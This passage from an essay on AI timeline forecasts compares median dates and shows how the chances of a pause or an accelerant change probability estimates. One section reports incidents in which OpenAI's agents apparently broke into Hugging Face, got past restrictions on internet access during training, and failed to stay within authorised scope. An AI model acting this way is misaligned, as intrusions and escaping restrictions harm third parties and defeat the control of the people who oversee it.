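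Lifland and colleagues did not have time to rebuild the model, so they selected the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The result depends on the extreme tail of distributions that were largely guesses. In the typical selected simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all settled on 2027 as the likely year, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

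METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the computing power available for experiments is another likely cause. If this computing power increased while AI was also becoming more helpful, an estimate that leaves it out will overstate AI's contribution because of omitted-variable bias. If extra experiments accounted for half of a doubling on the logarithmic scale and AI for the rest, AI's contribution would be 1.4 times instead of 1.7. The feedback would then be weaker, and progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed.

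Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from AI research to other fields. The AI Futures Model treats top-expert-dominating AI as a further milestone on the same path, but sceptics think it will require data from those fields, which is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this. The objection does not affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, though opinions differ on that too. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

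### Pauses that respond to capability

All these forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not decided whether its dates allowed for them. Its documentation implied that the dates did, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. Since then its forecasts have been explicitly conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, so a forecast from 2025 and one from late 2026 may not refer to quite the same thing.

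To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs the chance of a pause and its effect. Suppose she gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance by some date if there is no long pause. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of such a pause, which would lower the milestone's chance to 10 per cent. Overall, the chance is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

This calculation treats pauses as independent of how fast AI is progressing, like strikes or storms. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that pauses depend partly on that progress, since less capable agents could hardly have caused them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. It had found in July that its own agents had probably broken into the AI company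 Hugging Face. In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The pauses seem to have been short. *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, reports that on 17 November OpenAI published a system card, the safety document that normally accompanies a new model, and rated Astra 6.2 "High" for its ability to improve AI. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause lowers the horizon by only about 8 per cent. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that companies respond to capability, but weak evidence about the chance of a long, industry-wide halt.

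Forecasts can prompt a response too. After giving their November dates, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, also called for a pause. State laws and negotiations with the White House and Congress are slowly creating requirements for independent audits. If such measures tighten as AI becomes more capable, they will work like people's response to COVID-19 deaths, and a random term with a fixed distribution will not represent them.

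The link between fast progress and a pause lowers the overall forecast. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or slow path, a pause is more likely on the fast path, and a pause cuts the chance of the milestone to a fifth.

| | Fast path | Slow path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone if nobody pauses | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a long pause | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of the milestone after a pause | 18% | 2% | 10% |
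| Overall chance of the milestone | 54% | 9% | 32% |

The averages in the first three rows are the same as before, but the overall chance is 32 per cent instead of 38, because pauses happen mostly when the milestone would otherwise have been close.

The example also shows that "conditional on no pause" has two meanings. If somebody could prevent every pause, the chance of the milestone would be 50 per cent. Among the futures in which no pause occurs, the chance is 39 per cent, because a larger share of them are on the slow path. The AI Futures Project's wording fits the first meaning, since the project forecasts what is technically feasible. Anyone who later checks such forecasts against years without a pause should expect the milestone less often than the stated 50 per cent.

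Some omitted influences push the other way. Companies might find research methods that need fewer experiments, for example, or AI might speed up the production of chips. Return to the first calculation and add a 20 per cent chance of such an accelerant, which raises the milestone's chance to 80 per cent and never coincides with a pause. Half of the probability then remains for neither event, and the total is

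0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 44%

A forecaster who subtracts something for pauses and adds nothing for accelerants will therefore be too cautious.

### Why published medians are hard to compare

Other well-known forecasts do not exclude pauses. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can submit predictions, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives medians of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. These dates are much later than 2027, partly because the forecasts come with different conditions.

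Metaculus forecasters are supposed to allow for everything that might happen, including regulation, wars and pauses. Suppose one of them gives general AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by October 2032 if there is no long pause, and a 20 per cent chance if there is one. If she thinks a pause is as likely as not, her overall chance is 50 per cent, so her median is October 2032 even though she expects rapid progress if nobody intervenes.

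The Institute's dates are instead conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2100, which its experts give an 80 per cent chance. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because the 80 per cent and the 2050 date are both medians across many people. Allowing for pauses likewise makes the AI Futures Project's dates later.

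The definitions differ as well. The Institute requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best experts, which is a higher standard in most respects. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel only at AI research, so comparing its date with the Institute's 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. The Institute and Metaculus forecasts also predate METR's November report, as the Institute questioned its experts in April and May and the Metaculus figure is from July.

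Even after these adjustments, a large disagreement about the speed of progress would probably remain, since the AI Futures Project gives its more demanding milestone a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being reached by the end of 2027. Recent forecasting records somewhat support the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

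AI progress has also been slower than in the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These comparisons cover less than two years and mostly concern test scores and other measurable results, so they are weak evidence of whether AI will match experts at everything else by 2032 or 2050.
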